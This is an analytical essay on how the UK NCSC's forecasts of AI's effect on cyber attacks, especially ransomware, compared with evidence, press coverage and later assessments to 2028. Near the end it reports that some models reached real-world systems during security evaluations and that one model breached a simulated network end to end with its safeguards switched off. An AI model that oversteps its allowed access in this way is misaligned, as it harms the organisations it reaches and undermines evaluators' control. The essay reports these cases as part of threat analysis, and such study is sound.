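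The survey is an unreliable guide to ransomware. DSIT carried out the latest round between August and December 2025 and relied on businesses to report their own attacks. Its earlier results have conflicted with the ICO's. According to The Record, ransomware fell from 17% of incidents in 2020 to 4% in 2021 in DSIT's data but rose from 20% to 28% in the ICO's. The survey's own figures can also show different trends, apparently because DSIT measures cyber crime separately from breaches in general. Tech Monitor reports that ransomware rose from under 0.5% of businesses to 1%, or about 19,000 businesses, in the 2025 survey.

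Police figures are far smaller. Report Fraud's *Don’t pay the ransom* (2026) counts 323 organisations that reported a ransomware attack between April 2025 and March 2026. If the estimate of 19,000 is also roughly right for that year, fewer than one victim in fifty told the police. The organisations reported total losses of about £270,000, whereas Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of its 2025 attack at about £196 million.

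Global counts are no more reliable. *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company BlackFog counted 1,174 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025, up 49% from 2024. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* counts 1,173 confirmed attacks in 2025, down from 1,533. The 2025 totals are almost identical, but the trends are opposite because the two companies' 2024 figures were so different. BlackFog also counted 7,079 victims on the sites where gangs publish stolen data, up 37%. Those sites mostly list victims who refused to pay, so the count can rise just because more victims refuse.

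The predicted rise in impact has better support, at least for 2024–25, when nationally significant incidents more than doubled. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reports that 18 incidents had the potential to seriously disrupt essential services, up by nearly half in the third consecutive annual increase. The share of breached businesses that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, according to NI Business Info's summary of the survey. But nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in 2025–26, to below their level of two years earlier.

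The NCSC's incident totals are also not a good measure of ransomware. In 2023–24 it received 317 ransomware reports, which led to only 20 of the 430 incidents it handled and 13 of the 89 it rated nationally significant. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states.

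The payment figures are more relevant. The 24.3% must be a share of victims, since far fewer businesses than that suffer a ransomware attack. Eastern Eye gives an average payment of $296,000 in 2025. A higher share of victims paying could mean that criminals were getting better at finding damaging material in stolen data, or that they had chosen victims less able to withstand a shutdown.

### What would have happened without AI

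Even a perfect count of attacks would not settle the NCSC's claim, because the claim is about what AI adds. Testing it would require comparing the attacks that happened with those that would have happened in the same two years without AI, which nobody can observe.

Factors other than AI also affected the amount of ransomware. In February 2024, less than a month after the assessment came out, police forces led by the National Crime Agency took over the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware threat. If this and other police work had cut ransomware by 20%, and AI had raised what remained by 15%, the total would have fallen by 8% (0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92), and the NCSC would still have been right about AI's effect. Similarly, a 30% rise after a run of newly discovered software flaws might have nothing to do with AI.

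Investigators could get closer to an answer by taking a random sample of attacks, recording where the criminals used AI, and estimating how far they would have got without it. The leaked chats and Anthropic's reports contain some of the necessary detail, but the cases they cover are not a random sample.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to attackers who used AI. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers objected that it treated almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and MIT took the paper down late that year. Even a sound figure would not have shown how much the attacks depended on AI, because it would have counted a gang that used a chatbot to fix the grammar in its ransom note the same as one that could not have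 attacked without AI.

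## How the press reported the assessment and how the NCSC's view changed

The NCSC issued a press release with the assessment on 24 January 2024, and the ransomware judgement sounded more certain there than in the assessment itself. Under the headline "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI", the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks – including ransomware". NCSC-A had not written "including ransomware", and had judged the effect on ransomware only "likely", two bands lower on the probability yardstick. Later in the release, the NCSC repeated that judgement but left out "likely", writing that better access "will contribute" to the threat.

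The extra words may have come from a passage where the analysts wrote that attackers, "including ransomware actors", were already using AI and would almost certainly continue to. But attackers could keep using AI without ransomware increasing. The judgement on faster analysis of stolen data could have justified the stronger wording, but the analysts didn't apply it to ransomware.

The release left out the word "uneven" but did mention that the quantity and quality of training data would constrain generative AI. James Babbage of the National Crime Agency, quoted in the release, was closer to the analysts on ransomware, calling the threat "likely to increase". He went beyond them by saying that AI services lower barriers to entry, "increasing the number of cyber criminals". NCSC-A had predicted more successful break-ins, which could happen without any increase in the number of criminals.

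The best-known line came from Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, who called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". She meant that AI would make familiar threats such as ransomware worse but would not fundamentally change the overall risk in the near term. Her comment reflected a key judgement in the assessment, that the threat to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques. The analysts gave that judgement no probability, and they had assumed that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur. Cameron didn't mention this assumption, which made a forecast of gradual change more likely.

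### What reporters kept and lost

The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* made the strongest version of the ransomware claim. "Surge" implies a large increase, but NCSC-A did not estimate the size. The Record also described "almost certain" as the highest confidence rating that British analysts use, when it is the highest band of probability. The analysts published no confidence ratings. The article cited the jump in British ransomware reports in 2023, but those figures do not show whether AI was involved. The Record covered the limits of AI very well, including the uneven benefits, the need for training data and the judgement that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

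Computer Weekly's *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC* also used "almost certainly" for the ransomware threat in its opening, but "likely" in its standfirst. It added that AI had not really been a factor in ransomware so far, but the NCSC had written in its assessment that ransomware groups were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding.

Reuters was more careful. Pearson (2024), in *AI rise will lead to increase in cyberattacks, GCHQ warns*, wrote that a lower barrier to entry would "likely contribute" to ransomware, and quoted both the headline judgement and its qualification that the impact would be uneven. The story doesn't quote Cameron or Babbage, so Pearson probably worked from the assessment itself. The other outlets discussed here that made a claim about ransomware all quoted the press release and stated the claim more strongly than the assessment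 did. The error seems to have come from the release, though a handful of articles is weak evidence.

Pearson reported that opportunistic hackers would get the biggest increase in capability but left out the qualification that they would start "from low base". A reader could easily conclude that these hackers were about to become the most dangerous.

The Next Web's *States could already produce AI malware that evades cybersecurity defences, experts warn* (2024) took its headline from a judgement about data. NCSC-A saw a "realistic possibility", just under an even chance, that highly capable states had enough malware to train a model for this purpose. The Next Web skipped the steps from data to a working model, and the vague "could" hid the gap. It was the only one of these outlets to print the yardstick, and its caption, "It's not quite odds-on, but near enough", correctly describes a "realistic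 possibility". But that probability applied only to states having enough data.

The Guardian led with scam emails. There was no qualifier for a reporter to omit, because the NCSC's assessment stated that AI "will make it difficult for everyone" to tell whether an email is genuine.

### Specialists' reactions

Some specialists valued the assessment mainly because the NCSC had written it. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, observed that security vendors usually drive the discussion of AI threats, which makes it hard to separate real dangers from hype or scaremongering. The three experts Muncaster interviewed agreed with the NCSC, but they had some commercial interest in the subject. All worked for companies that sell security or anti-fraud products, though one was also an academic.

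That academic, Jason Nurse of CybSafe and the University of Kent, thought malware that adapts to its victim's systems was not an immediate concern. Nurse was more worried about deepfakes (faked audio or video of real people), which criminals can use in phone calls to staff or to get past identity checks. NCSC-A didn't discuss deepfakes, even though they are an obvious tool for social engineering.

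A later vendor article, ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, called the 2024 document "a measured assessment" and found that many of its predictions had come true.

The clearest critic was Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, who told Computer Weekly that the effect of generative AI on cyber crime "seems to be overestimated, to put it mildly". He said that criminal groups had used other forms of AI for years and that ransomware was already a mature and efficient industry. He also said that language models could write phishing emails and primitive malware, but could not launder ransoms or set up servers that are hard to shut down.

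The last point resembles the argument Lyne and MacColl made for RUSI two years later, and it is a good reason to doubt that established gangs would gain much. The first is weaker. Kolochenko concluded from it that language models were unlikely to "revolutionise" the gangs' operations, but the NCSC had not said they would. The point about laundering matters most for people working alone. A novice who can buy those services from other criminals doesn't need a model to provide them. Much of the disagreement was about the size of the effect, which neither side had estimated.

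### How the judgements changed

NCSC-A has published two further assessments. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out on 7 May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, came out in November 2026, the same month as the annual review. The table compares the original judgements with the May 2025 assessment and with the NCSC's public statements of November and December 2026.

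| January 2024 | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI "almost certainly" increases the volume and impact of attacks | 2025: "almost certainly" more frequent and intense. 2026: "highly likely" to gain speed, scale and efficiency | Kept |
| The threat comes from improvements to existing techniques (no probability) | 2025: "highly likely". 2026: still more likely than the discovery of brand new flaws | Kept, with a probability |
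| AI helps attackers mainly with social engineering | 2025: the most significant development "highly likely" to be in finding and exploiting software flaws | Replaced |
| Criminal and commercial markets "almost certainly" spread AI capability | 2025: "highly likely" | Lowered by one band |
| Sophisticated uses "highly likely" to stay with attackers who have data, expertise and money | 2025: only highly capable states get the full potential in the near term. 2026: top models' capability "likely" to reach open models during 2027 | Kept, then weakened |
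| Easier access "likely" adds to ransomware | 2025: absent. 2026: "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware by 2028 | Dropped, then replaced by a different claim |
| Attackers train AI on stolen data | 2025: attackers process stolen data, with no mention of training on it | Dropped in 2025 |
| No breakthrough in transformative AI (assumption) | 2025: "Technical surprise is likely" | Dropped |

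### From deceiving people to exploiting software

The biggest change in the NCSC's view in May 2025 was about exploits. In 2024 it had expected AI to bring only limited gains in work on them, but it now expected the most significant development to come from "AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development".

Attackers can use AI to exploit known flaws before organisations install the fixes, or to find zero-days. The NCSC said that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. For zero-days, the analysts expected gains for skilled attackers who can adapt a model or build their own. The threat to most organisations was therefore the exploitation of known flaws. The advice that follows is to install updates faster, because teaching staff to recognise phishing emails does not fix an unpatched server.

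NCSC-A kept the view that AI's effect on the cyber threat would be evolutionary. It judged it "highly likely" (a probability of 80% to 90%) that AI would increase attacks by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The judgement behind Cameron's line had not been given a probability before.

The analysts also called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", a 25% to 35% chance, because skilled people would have to stay involved. That judgement doesn't cover simple attacks that run by themselves. The analysts then warned that "Technical surprise is likely". This was more candid than the 2024 assessment, which had assumed there would be no breakthrough. But the warning is hard to use because NCSC-A didn't say what sort of surprise it had in mind, which judgements a surprise would overturn, or whether the 25% to 35% already allows for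 one.

NCSC-A also changed its view of defence. In 2024 it had written that defenders' use of AI would offset the threat by an unknown amount. In 2025 it saw only a remote chance, at most about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It therefore expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. The NCSC led its press release with that divide, which was a better choice than ransomware had been because the analysts had rated the divide almost certain.

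### "Transforming" the threat

The analysts continued to describe the change as evolutionary, but official language moved away from Cameron's. In its December 2024 annual review, the NCSC (2024) wrote that AI was already "transforming the cyber threat". Tech Monitor reported that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's operations director, said at the launch of the May 2025 assessment that AI "is transforming the cyber threat landscape", almost exactly the reverse of what Cameron had said sixteen months earlier.

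The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. NCSC-A was describing attackers' methods, while Chichester was talking about the threat as a whole, including the volume of attacks and the number of systems exposed to them. Even an old method can create a new problem if attackers can use it on a much larger scale. "Evolutionary not revolutionary" blurred this distinction, because Cameron went straight from saying that the methods were familiar to saying that the risk was not transformed.

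On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint call to business leaders. In the NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they wrote that frontier models, the most capable ones, would be "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". They added: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

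This was not an intelligence assessment. The agencies wrote that they "anticipated" models exceeding "current industry expectations". "Anticipated" is not a term on the yardstick, and the prediction is hard to check. The agencies did not claim that attackers' methods would be new. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interpreted the message as saying that AI would intensify existing threats rather than simply replace them with new kinds of attack. The agencies' advice was correspondingly ordinary: expose fewer systems, install updates faster, replace unsupported technology, control who has access and rehearse for incidents.

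Three months later, Martin wrote that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" was still unclear. But over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done something unusual by reaching real-world systems during security evaluations. They mostly used old, basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

In October the NCSC introduced a blog post on its research agenda with the words "A revolution is underway at the intersection of AI and cyber security". This does not strictly contradict Cameron, who was speaking about the near term, and the original two-year forecast period had ended that January.

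### The forecasts to 2028

In a lecture at RUSI in June 2026, Cameron's successor, Richard Horne, previewed the NCSC's thinking about 2028. By then, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. This was in line with the 2025 assessment but put much more emphasis on services such as power, water and hospitals.

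In its annual review of 3 November, the NCSC went further and judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Constantin also quotes its view that China, Russia and other states were highly likely to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals".

The 2026 ransomware forecast is not comparable with the 2024 one, although it appears to be an upgrade from "likely". The 2024 forecast was about whether AI would add to ransomware worldwide. The 2026 forecast would come true with a single attack on British infrastructure, and the malware could be "AI-powered" even if AI made little difference to the outcome. But the 2026 forecast is much easier to check, because it specifies a date, a place and a recognisable event.

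The review also kept the judgement about existing techniques, in a weaker form. Its chapter on AI, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that attackers were more likely to use AI to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. The same article describes governments and companies working on urgent updates the week before, after researchers using AI had discovered two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. AI could evidently help find new flaws, but the NCSC's claim was about how attackers would mostly use it.

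Horne saw the continued use of existing attack methods as a reason for alarm, though Cameron had drawn reassurance from much the same premise in 2024. Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, and said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin reported. It was because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "once unimaginable". "Real prospect" is not a term from the probability yardstick, so Horne's audience could not tell how likely he thought the rise was.

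The headlines repeated the pattern of 2024. The title of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". It omitted "highly likely", which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that no such attack happens, and changed one ransomware attack to attacks in general. The Straits Times ran Reuters' story as *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), though the text kept "highly likely". AsiaOne's headline overstated the probability with "will face", while its first sentence understated it with "will likely face", one probability band below the NCSC's "highly likely".

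### The "major step change" of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, prompted the post. The technology news site KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the institute's hardest simulated company network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168, although the institute had planted no flaw for it to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models in the test, never succeeded.

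The result casts doubt on two of the NCSC's earlier judgements. The NCSC had expected that skilled people would have to remain involved in advanced attacks to 2027, but the model worked from start to finish without help. The NCSC had also judged that AI improves existing techniques. The institute said the two successful models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its simulated networks before.

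But neither judgement is clearly wrong yet. The network had no security team, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection, as an advanced attack on a real company usually must. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Haigh warned in the post against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

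The NCSC was less reassuring about weaker organisations. It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. "Possible" is not on the probability yardstick, and "perhaps likely" could mean almost anything from an even chance to 75%. The centre expected such attacks to be detectable, though defenders would still need to respond in time.

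The post also shortened the period in which only a few would be expected to have the best capability. The institute's work suggested that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four to six months behind the leading ones, and the NCSC expected them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. If the gap holds, that would happen by about May. The 2024 assessment had described it as only a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread. The NCSC now wanted organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours, and told them that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier, a period that includes its own first two assessments, was likely to be out of date.
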